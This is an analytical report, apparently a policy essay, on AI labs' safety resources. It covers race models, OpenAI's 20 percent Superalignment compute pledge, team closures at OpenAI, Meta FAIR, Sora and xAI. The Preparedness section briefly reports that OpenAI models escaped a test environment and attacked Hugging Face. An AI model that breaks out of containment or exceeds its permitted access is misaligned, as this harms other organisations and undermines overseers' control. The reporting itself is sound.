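Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth se, so the gain per unit of safety given up is se/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its system is now more dangerous, so the loss per unit is 1/n. Teams stop cutting safety when se/μ equals 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

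The formula shows what makes the race more dangerous. Safety falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile, and rises with μ, meaning that skill matters more than taking risks. The paper also has formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
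|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is more dangerous when teams have information than when they have none. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety, whereas a team that knows nothing has no particular reason to think the cut will decide the race. Adding teams can lower the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took a gamble.

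These percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. The model assumes one race with one winner, while actual companies release a series of AI systems and several earn money at once. It also assumes that safety work always slows a team down, and leaves out where the resources for safety come from.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms with scarce resources competing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. This resembles dilution as defined earlier, but the cause is the number of competitors rather than a growing budget.

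Above a certain number of firms, they race to reach AGI even though each expects it to do more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, published their explanation that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Firms can use those resources to become safer when there are few competitors, but the extra resources make the outcome more dangerous when there are many.

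The amount of safety work an AI system needs also depends on how capable it is. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes this effect in a model where firms buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. The parameter θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. In one case, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute that firms devote to it.

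Suppose a company in that case doubles both its safety compute and its performance compute. If θ is 0, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 41 percent. If θ is 2, they worsen by 29 percent, for example from an 80 percent chance of avoiding one to 74 percent. The company would then have to quadruple its safety compute, rather than double it, to keep the odds unchanged. So a company can become less safe without diluting safety's share of its compute.

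Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute increases the risk when firms are alike and performance improves faster than safety. Making compute cheaper for just one firm can also increase the risk, but a large enough subsidy puts that firm so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. They warn that this last result depends on the prize staying the same size. Better AI models usually earn more money, so a leading company might use its advantage to extend its lead instead. The findings come from solving their mathematical model at many settings, which makes them weaker than general proofs.

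Competition can also increase risk without taking anything from safety budgets. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each keep safety at 5 percent of compute and choose only how much to spend on capability research. Three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on capability research, they would take 69 months.

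Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during the race and finds that the common limit would lower it to about 4 percent. Raising every lab's safety share to 25 percent would lower it only to about 54 percent, because fast development leaves little time for safety knowledge to build up. Labs move fast because they want the prize for coming first and because each bears only part of the danger its haste creates. The prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk, averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two causes. That figure depends heavily on the assumed strength of competition, which Gan set so that labs would choose to spend half their compute on capability research.

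Racing is not always the best response to a rival. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Danger arises when their AI systems get ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, both race. When it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When it is high, only restraint can last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the common view that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, partly because racing by one side makes the other more likely to race.

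The models also differ on whether companies should know how advanced their rivals are. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race, that knowledge is usually more dangerous than complete ignorance. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm could build a large lead before its rival noticed. The results differ because teams in the first model choose their level of safety once, while firms in the second can keep responding to each other. AI companies make repeated decisions, so the second model fits them better in this respect. But in that model safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms spend, so it can't show whether competition shrinks safety budgets.

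The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI companies that delay a release for extra testing risk losing customers to less cautious competitors. It also finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence of how well these work over time. Competition evidently leaves companies some freedom to spend on safety.

### How flagship products can help safety work

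The opposing view is that a successful product benefits safety work overall, even if safety staff sometimes move to the product temporarily. The argument is that product revenue funds safety research, public use reveals faults, and safety researchers need access to the strongest models. Each claim is plausible, but a launch does not guarantee any of these benefits.

Revenue is the simplest way for a product launch to make up for the safety work it displaces. Suppose a company moves ten safety researchers to a launch for three months, losing 30 months of safety work. Income from the product then pays for five additional safety researchers for a year. They provide 60 months of work, or only 30 useful months if they each need six months to learn the job. Even then, safety work breaks even by the end of that year and gains from then on. If managers instead spend all the new income on training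 the next model, the safety teams never recover the 30 months. The argument therefore depends on how much of the extra income reaches safety teams, which companies' accounts do not show.

The race models give this argument some support. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a very large advantage lets a firm be safe, and UChicago Harris reports that extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors. However, the AI market may not meet either condition.

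Products can also reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, testers who run 3,000 conversations have about a 0.3 percent chance of seeing it, while a release that produces three million has a 95 percent chance. Public use is therefore hard to replace for finding faults that are rare, mild and easy to correct. This doesn't hold for a fault that could help someone cause mass harm, because the first sighting may be the accident itself. Even for mild faults, a company may not need a full launch, since three million conversations is few for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

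Safety researchers need access to advanced models because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in capable systems. A method for detecting deception might work well on a weak model that deceives clumsily but fail on a stronger one. Gan's equations allow the productivity of safety research to change as models improve, although the main calculations hold it constant. A company can give researchers access to a strong model without selling it to the public or rushing the next one.

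Commercial pressure may also favour safety. Jensen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In such a market θ is low or negative, and competition need not reduce spending on safety. This pressure is strongest for faults that customers notice and care about. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files, for example, will lose its maker business. The pressure is weaker for a model that would help a stranger make a weapon, because the people harmed never bought it and most customers would never find out.

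### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A single figure for safety's share of compute, such as Anthropic's 6 percent, fits all of these accounts. They differ in what should happen over time and after particular events:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards favour visible work | Safety effort rises when promotion rules give it more credit, even if deadlines and competitors stay the same | New promotion rules change nothing |
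| Late repairs displace early work | Staff borrowed for a launch return late or not at all, and each new model has more late faults than the last | Staff return promptly and the next model is well prepared |
| Competition forces haste | Testing periods shrink after a rival's release, and lengthen when rivals slow down | Testing periods do not respond to rivals |
| Flagship products help safety | After a product succeeds, safety teams gain staff and compute and find more serious faults before harm occurs | Income grows but safety teams and their results do not |

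None of these observations would be conclusive alone. A rival's release might coincide with a change of management, and a safety team might find more faults because the new model has more of them. Comparing safety teams with other research teams in the same company would help. If every long-term project loses staff before a launch, the cause is probably not specific to safety.

More than one explanation may apply to the same company. A rival's release could shorten a deadline, which could overload staff enough to start a cycle of late repairs. The company could then promote the people who rescued the launch. In that case, better rewards for safety work would achieve little while staff remained overloaded. An agreement with the rival would not end the cycle either, because in Repenning's simulation the decline continues after the extra work is gone.

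## Compute: how it is promised, budgeted and reassigned

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented case of a company promising compute to safety work and then, according to people who knew the team, withholding it. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and dissolved it ten months later. Since then the company has publicly moved resources twice, once to improve ChatGPT and once to concentrate on coding and business customers. These moves clearly hurt some research teams and products badly, but there is much less evidence that they hurt safety work.

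### From purchase to quarterly budget

In a letter to OpenAI, US senator Elizabeth Warren put the company's commitments to AI infrastructure at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, including $250 billion for Microsoft's cloud services. That averages $175 billion a year, more than 13 times OpenAI's revenue in 2025. The company was not making a profit as of December 2025 (Associated Press, 2025). Commitments on this scale give managers a strong reason to assign chips to whatever will bring in customers or investors soonest. The commitments should also give OpenAI far more compute to allocate in later years, but the purchase contracts don't determine how much of it safety researchers will get.

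Leaders decide how much compute each team gets when they set budgets. OpenAI reassessed each team's compute every quarter, according to Kahn's 2024 Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*. Between budgets, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects. A four-year promise of compute therefore depends on about 16 quarterly budgets, and a team that gets too little in one has to rely on executives granting its flex requests until the next.

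### The promise of 20 percent

OpenAI's Superalignment team aimed to find, within four years, a way to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an automated researcher about as able as a human one and then use "vast amounts of compute" to run its work at scale. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. Leike wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

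The promise covered less than a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would own, but it was easy to misread. The South China Morning Post reported in its headline that the project would consume a fifth of the company's computing power. Even the team did not know how OpenAI would calculate the amount. One of Kahn's sources said there was never a clear metric, and that the promise could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent a year at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

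The gap between these readings is large, and growth in OpenAI's total compute shrinks all of them. Call the company's capacity in July 2023 one unit, and suppose that it doubles smoothly every year. The doubling is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement. Capacity after t years is then 2^t units, and the total compute available over four years is the area under that curve:

(2^4 − 1) / ln 2 = 15 / 0.693 ≈ 21.6 capacity-years

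One capacity-year is the work that all of OpenAI's July 2023 capacity could do in a year. Under the generous reading, safety researchers use 20 percent of that capacity for all four years, or 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 capacity-years. This is 3.7 percent of the 21.6 capacity-years available in the period. Under the 5 percent reading, they use 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 capacity-years, or 0.9 percent. The share would be the same if most of those 0.2 capacity-years came in the fourth year, but the researchers would wait three years for that compute.

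The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth in total compute | 20 percent of starting capacity each year | 5 percent of starting capacity each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% |
| Doubling | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Tripling | 1.1% | 0.3% |

OpenAI's spending on compute has recently been growing about threefold a year, so assuming that compute doubles each year may understate its growth. Even with doubling, a promise of 20 percent of all compute would have been worth 4.3 capacity-years, more than five times as much as under the generous reading and over 20 times as much as under the 5 percent reading.

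Under the promise, safety's share of compute would therefore shrink as total compute grew. If total compute doubles every year, a fixed block equal to 20 percent of the starting capacity makes up 14 percent of all compute in the first year, 7 percent in the second and less than 2 percent in the fourth. OpenAI could have kept its word exactly while safety's share fell by seven-eighths between the first year and the fourth. Anyone who drafts a minimum share for safety work has to decide whether it applies to a company's current compute or to a past total.

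### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it received far less than 20 percent. They spoke anonymously, saying they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company or both. In their account, leaders routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

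Leike supported part of this account on the record after resigning in May 2024, writing that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and had sometimes struggled for compute (CNN, 2024). Leike also wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In the posts, Leike gave no amounts and did not name a product that had received the team's chips.

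Kahn's sources gave no amounts either, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then. If the company owed the team 20 percent from the first year, it had. If it owed 5 percent a year, the answer depends on whether "far less" than 20 meant 4 percent or half a percent. If it planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it had not yet broken the promise. The refusals count against this last reading, because OpenAI could have told the team about such a schedule, and Kahn's source said that it never did.

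The refusals alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because Kahn does not report how often other teams' flex requests succeeded, and researchers elsewhere in OpenAI later complained of refusals too. A team of about 25 people might not have been able to make good use of a fifth of the company's 2023 capacity, but it could evidently have used more than it got. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

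People close to the team disagreed about the cause. Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never resumed work at the company, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the boardroom conflict may explain some of what Leike blamed on products. Both causes could have contributed, since it is easier to take chips for a product launch from a team without a powerful advocate. No published account identifies which project used the missing compute.

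Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's posts by thanking him and writing that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. In the passages Kahn quotes, they did not dispute the compute shortage. They described an approach based on rigorous testing and close feedback, which Kahn took to mean more emphasis on models then in development and less on theories about controlling much stronger ones. OpenAI later said that it was putting more computing infrastructure and staff into safety testing, according to CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* (2025). Total safety compute may therefore have grown even while the Superalignment team was short of it. If so, OpenAI changed which dangers it studied, and critics would have to argue that the research it dropped was more valuable than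 the extra testing.

### The reply to the senators

In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to research on AI safety (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked the company to describe the steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, to state the percentage that safety research actually received.

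Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company was upholding the commitment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) described the commitment as 20 percent of the company's computing resources over multiple years, but Kwon's own wording covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety efforts across the company, not for one team.

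| Text | 20 percent of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, opening paragraph | Compute secured by July 2023 | The effort for which OpenAI was starting the team | Not given for the compute, though the goal was four years away |
| Announcement, later paragraph | Compute secured by July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment, with contributions from many teams | Four years |
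| Senators' question | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not given |
| OpenAI's reply | Compute secured by July 2023 | AI safety across the company | Several years |

The announcement partly supports Kwon, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute, but it does not support extending the promise to AI safety in general. In 2023 OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT and other current models safer. If those efforts count towards the 20 percent, OpenAI could have met some or all of its promise with work it was already doing.

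The senators also made their question easier to answer by asking for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honour its commitment, so the company could say yes without giving a figure. It would have been better to ask how many chip-hours each kind of safety work had used since July 2023, and what total OpenAI was measuring them against. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any count of the compute delivered so far. Without one, outsiders can say that the Superalignment team probably did not get what the announcement led people to expect, but they cannot tell whether OpenAI as a whole is keeping the promise as Kwon defined it.

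### The code red and the turn to ChatGPT

Quarterly budgets are of little use when a rival releases a better model halfway through the quarter. Altman sent his "code red" memo on 1 December 2025, a few weeks after Google released Gemini 3. It called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to an unnamed person quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The aim was to make the chatbot faster, more reliable and more personal. Gizmodo reported that the plan included temporarily moving staff between teams.

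The projects that the memo delayed were all commercial. The published accounts do not identify the teams that lent staff, so it is unclear whether those staff included safety researchers. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

The Financial Times report on OpenAI's longer shift towards ChatGPT, which The Irish Times carried in February 2026, relies mainly on unnamed current and former employees. People familiar with the matter said the teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year. A former senior employee described feeling like a "second-class citizen" compared with people on the company's main projects.

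Most of these losses affected long-term research that was not safety work. Jerry Tworek's rejected project was capability research. Sora and DALL-E are products and the research behind them. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left after suggesting that OpenAI's economic research was turning into promotion of the company, which is a complaint about independence. Of the departures the newspaper names, only Andrea Vallone's clearly involved protecting people from harm, and the reported problem in her case was an "impossible" task, not a lack of chips.

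OpenAI's reply was equally uninformative about safety. Mark Chen said that long-term research takes most of the company's compute, but that category includes capability research, so his statement could be true whether safety research receives 10 percent of compute or 1 percent. The report does support a narrower point about the Superalignment team. By early 2026, at least, OpenAI was refusing compute to many researchers whose work lay outside its main models, so safety researchers with unusual ideas may have been turned down for the same reason as other researchers.

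### Sora and the "side quests"

OpenAI released Sora as a separate app in September 2025, and it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. By January downloads had fallen 45 percent. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down the app and the service for outside developers, saying it wanted to narrow its focus and its use of staff and computing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Disney's planned $1 billion investment also ended. The week before the announcement, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*, which cites CNBC.

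Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that making videos for users cost OpenAI $15 million a day, or about $5.5 billion a year. The saving in March was probably smaller because demand had dropped. Safety research at Anthropic seems to use around $2 million of compute a day, about a seventh of Sora's reported cost, based on the rough estimate derived earlier from Anthropic's accounts.

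Sora's researchers could feel short of compute while their product used this much, because compute for serving users is allocated separately from compute for experiments. Similarly, a company may devote a lot of compute to filtering a product's output and very little to finding out why its models misbehave.

Reports of where the resources went next point to commercial work and to other capability research:

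- **Coding and business products.** Simo named these as the company's focus. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* likewise cites The Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI wanted to move resources to more profitable investments.
- **Robotics.** An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Sora's research team would continue to work on simulating the physical world, in order to advance robots.
- **Language models.** Brockman told Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models would lead to artificial general intelligence, and gave this belief as the reason for the change of direction.

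These accounts do not show whether any of Sora's compute went to safety work. OpenAI does not publish its internal allocations, and chips released by one product can pass through several teams. Chen took over responsibility for safety work on the day of the announcement, so one executive now had to provide for both research and safety. But if OpenAI had moved a noticeable part of the freed compute to safety, it would have had good reason to say so, and its public explanations were about focus, robotics and better models.

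Closing Sora may also have reduced the amount of safety work needed. Users had made unauthorised videos of public figures, and experts on faked video had criticised the app. OpenAI could now reassign the people and filters that policed it to other problems. But Axios points out that the AI agents OpenAI now favours act on users' behalf and raise new, untested questions of liability. If agents need closer monitoring than a video app did, safety staff could have more work to do with the same resources.

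Prominent projects can also lose compute. Sora had as much publicity as any AI product of its time, but its chips went to coding tools that few members of the public had heard of. Heath (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, attributes the decision to the shortage of chips. Expected income seems to have counted for more than fame when compute ran short. Core safety work usually has neither, so it would be vulnerable to losing compute whichever of the two decided the allocation.

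### Meta's research group

Compute shifted in a similar way at Meta, over a longer period. Its Fundamental AI Research group (FAIR), which dates from about 2013, let small teams pursue projects that might never produce useful results. These teams fought over scarce compute even before Meta's product groups became serious competitors for chips. McKay, citing a report by The Information, describes clashes within FAIR over limited compute as Meta hurried to produce language models (*Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*).

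Meta then built up a separate product group, GenAI, which made the Llama language models and Meta's digital assistant. People familiar with the matter told CNBC that from 2024, when chief product officer Chris Cox oversaw both groups, GenAI was "siphoning" computing resources and staff from FAIR. Two of them said that in early 2025 Meta also eliminated the post of Kim Hazelwood, a FAIR director who helped run the unit that managed FAIR's compute. All of CNBC's sources for the transfers are anonymous, and none gave an amount.

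Meta denied that it was retreating from FAIR. A spokesperson told CNBC that its commitment to the group "remains strong", and Joelle Pineau, FAIR's departing head, said that exploratory research still had strong support. Her successor, Rob Fergus, called the commitment "unwavering". Their statements, as CNBC published them, did not address the reported transfers of chips and staff. Five months later Meta cut jobs at FAIR but spared TBD Lab, the newer group working on its language models, which kept hiring (Fortune, 2025). The cuts also affected teams working on AI products and infrastructure.

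FAIR's best-known work was in areas such as machine translation and computer vision, and former employees told CNBC that executives had lost interest in its research on using AI to improve drug therapies. Meta may have missed scientific discoveries by losing such projects, but they were not core safety work. The case is more useful as evidence of how compute moves inside a company. The product group gained chips and people over more than a year, while executives could truthfully say that the research group still existed and had their support.

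## Safety teams and executives' attention

A company can change a safety team's work without taking away any of its chips, by changing whom the staff report to. OpenAI closed three teams with safety-related duties between May 2024 and February 2026. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed a fourth, Preparedness, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI kept at least some of the staff each time, so the number of closures is a poor measure of how much safety work the company lost.

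### What a new manager changes

Suppose six researchers who study whether models deceive people move from their own team into product groups, three to the group that builds a coding agent and three to the group behind a chatbot. Their pay and job titles may stay the same, but the head of each product group now sets their tasks. In a busy month, the head of the coding group will probably want the researchers there to stop the agent from deleting customers' files before they go back to studying deception in general.

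Safety researchers divided among product groups also see less of the evidence. If the coding agent and the chatbot each show faint signs of the same deceptive behaviour, each group may dismiss them as a quirk, whereas a team that saw both would be more likely to investigate. A company can make up for this by assigning someone to compare findings across groups, provided that person has time.

A separate safety team can pay for a test that no product group requested. Inside a product group, the test competes with new features for the manager's budget, while much of the benefit goes to other groups whose models have the fault it finds.

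Closing a team has less effect on the formal power to stop a launch, at least at OpenAI, because its Preparedness team never had a veto. Under the company's first rules on catastrophic risk, from December 2023, the team tested models, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and made recommendations, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. The chief executive could override the group, and the board could overrule the chief executive. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can still approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. But the group relies on test results, which may understate the danger if the testers work for a manager who wants to launch.

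### Four teams at OpenAI

| Team | Purpose | Date of closure | What happened to the staff | What happened to the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | May 2024 | Joined wider research groups; some resigned | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | October 2024 | Economists went to the chief economist, others to various teams | Miles Brundage resigned |
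| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission | Reported in February 2026 | All seven moved to other teams | Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist", then left in July 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing and containing catastrophic risks | Disputed; end of July 2026 according to the Financial Times | Senior staff in existing teams took charge of separate subjects | Dylan Scandinaro no longer heads it |

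Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had folded Superalignment into its broader research organisation. The resignations around the closure may have done more damage than the closure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

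OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 by October 2024, according to Obsolete's *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. If Kokotajlo's counts are right, AGI safety staff fell from roughly 4 percent of the company to under 1 percent, because their number shrank while the company grew. The dates of the safety counts and company headcounts do not match exactly, and Kokotajlo's counts leave out staff who worked on the safety of current models. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record on safe AI systems, but did not give a count.

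OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team but kept most of its staff. In a farewell message that Obsolete published, Brundage told colleagues that the economists would move to a new manager and the rest would join various other teams. Some projects would go to Mission Alignment, which Achiam was then building. OpenAI closed that team too, about 16 months later, so those projects had to move again or end. A policy researcher who had worked with Brundage on tests for dangerous abilities resigned soon after the reassignments, telling colleagues that there no longer seemed to be a place at OpenAI for that kind of work.

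It is less clear that Mission Alignment did core safety work. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its purpose as promoting the company's mission. Ropek (2026), in TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted OpenAI's description of a team that kept AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Ftrain reproduces a different version of that article's opening, which describes a team that explained the mission to employees and the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team the successor to Superalignment, but a team of seven with a communications role would have been very different from Superalignment, a research group of about 25. Mission Alignment's closure is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI cut safety research.

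### The dispute over Preparedness

Preparedness had a clearer safety role, which was to find out whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways of containing them. It was also responsible for safety drills and for helping to arrange outside audits, according to the OpenAI document that set out its duties.

*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI shut the team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team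 tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim, telling Constantin and Engadget, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for the article's first version and said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as the team's head. Constantin noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

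Neither side disputes that senior staff now run the work subject by subject. The reports differ on whether jobs were lost, and neither gives a number. Engadget's article still refers to "staff cuts", while Constantin found that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. Constantin's original article concluded that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain has it, but Jain runs all of safety and has other work to supervise. The practical test is whether the three subject leaders share a plan and a budget, and whether anyone has time to combine their findings. Understanding the Hugging Face attack, for example, would take both a cybersecurity group to study how the models broke into another company's systems and alignment researchers to study why the models left their test environment without permission.

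The change was probably also smaller than the first headlines implied. OpenAI had told Obsolete in April 2025 that preparedness work was spread across several teams, with the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had just left his post as head of Preparedness to work on healthcare applications. OpenAI had moved the previous head, Aleksander Mądry, to AI reasoning research in July 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had once been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

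In all, three people left the top Preparedness job in about two years. This turnover is better established than the disbandment. It could do as much harm, because each new head has to learn the tests and win executives' trust. The rules themselves survived, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But a company can keep such a policy in force while changing who carries it out, so the policy's survival does not show whether enough people still do the work.

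### Sam Altman's change of duties

OpenAI provides the clearest case of an executive's attention moving from safety to a high-profile project. On 24 March 2026, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams and would concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", The Information reported. Mark Chen took over responsibility for safety and Greg Brockman for security, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which cites the same report.

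Altman gave the reason himself, so outsiders don't have to infer it from anonymous accounts, but they still can't tell how much attention the safety teams lost. If Altman spent an hour a month on safety and Chen spends a day a week, the teams have gained attention. But Chen also has to produce stronger models. Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update* reported that OpenAI asked him to push the frontier "in capability and safety" when it appointed him chief research officer in March 2025. A request for more testing time may now go to the executive whose models it would delay.

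In July OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Jain became his interim replacement, as Zeff reported in WIRED. A concern from Jain therefore goes to Glaese and presumably to Chen before it reaches Altman. If Glaese and Chen each passed on only the half that seemed most urgent, Altman would hear a quarter of Jain's concerns. Leaving out minor problems would be sensible, but it would be dangerous to leave out problems that could delay a launch.

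Altman had stepped back from safety once before, in September 2024, when he left the board's Safety and Security Committee (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). The committee oversees decisions by OpenAI's executives, so it became more independent without the chief executive as a member. The handover of March 2026, by contrast, concerned day-to-day management, where Altman's authority over product teams could have helped safety staff get what they needed.

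### Safety as everyone's job at xAI

Two anonymous former employees of Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, describe a more drastic change in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), an article in The Verge. One, who had left earlier that year, called safety "a dead org" and said the company had let the safety team go. He said little review remained apart from basic filters, such as those for child sexual abuse material, and partly blamed this for Grok's turn towards sexual content. The other said engineers released changes immediately and that for a long time no human reviewed them.

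Anonymous former employees may have grievances, and the second left before the latest restructuring, so he could not describe its effects. But part of their account can easily be checked against the new organisation chart that Musk posted, on which Field found no safety team. xAI had previously had one. Its leader, Norman Mu, left the same week and credited the team with the company's first risk management framework and first model cards (public summaries of a model's abilities and limits). Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left at about the same time, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Ba thanked Musk and did not complain about safety in the announcement that Fortune quotes.

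Musk replied on X that "everyone's job is safety". MEXC reported that he said Tesla and SpaceX make safe products without a large, independent safety department. He also dismissed such departments as powerless and meant to reassure outsiders. He was defending the lack of a separate team, and did not contradict the former staff's claim that xAI no longer had one.

Musk is right that a safety department without power achieves little, but the comparison with his other companies is weak. US regulators license SpaceX's launches and can require Tesla to recall cars, so outsiders check the work even if no internal department does. A rocket explosion is also immediately obvious and expensive for the company, whereas investigators may never discover that a chatbot helped someone commit a crime. Making safety everyone's job also means that each engineer has to divide their effort between safety and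 launches. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of such divided work, a strong reward for launches can reduce safety effort to nothing.

### What departures can show

After Sutskever and Leike resigned in 2024, a Lawfare article concluded that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The resignations alone cannot support that conclusion, because people also leave over disagreements about methods or for more money at a rival. Altman's own explanation, given to The New Yorker and reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, was that "my vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. The remark points to a real disagreement over approach, but it also suggests that researchers doing traditional safety work had reason to expect less support.

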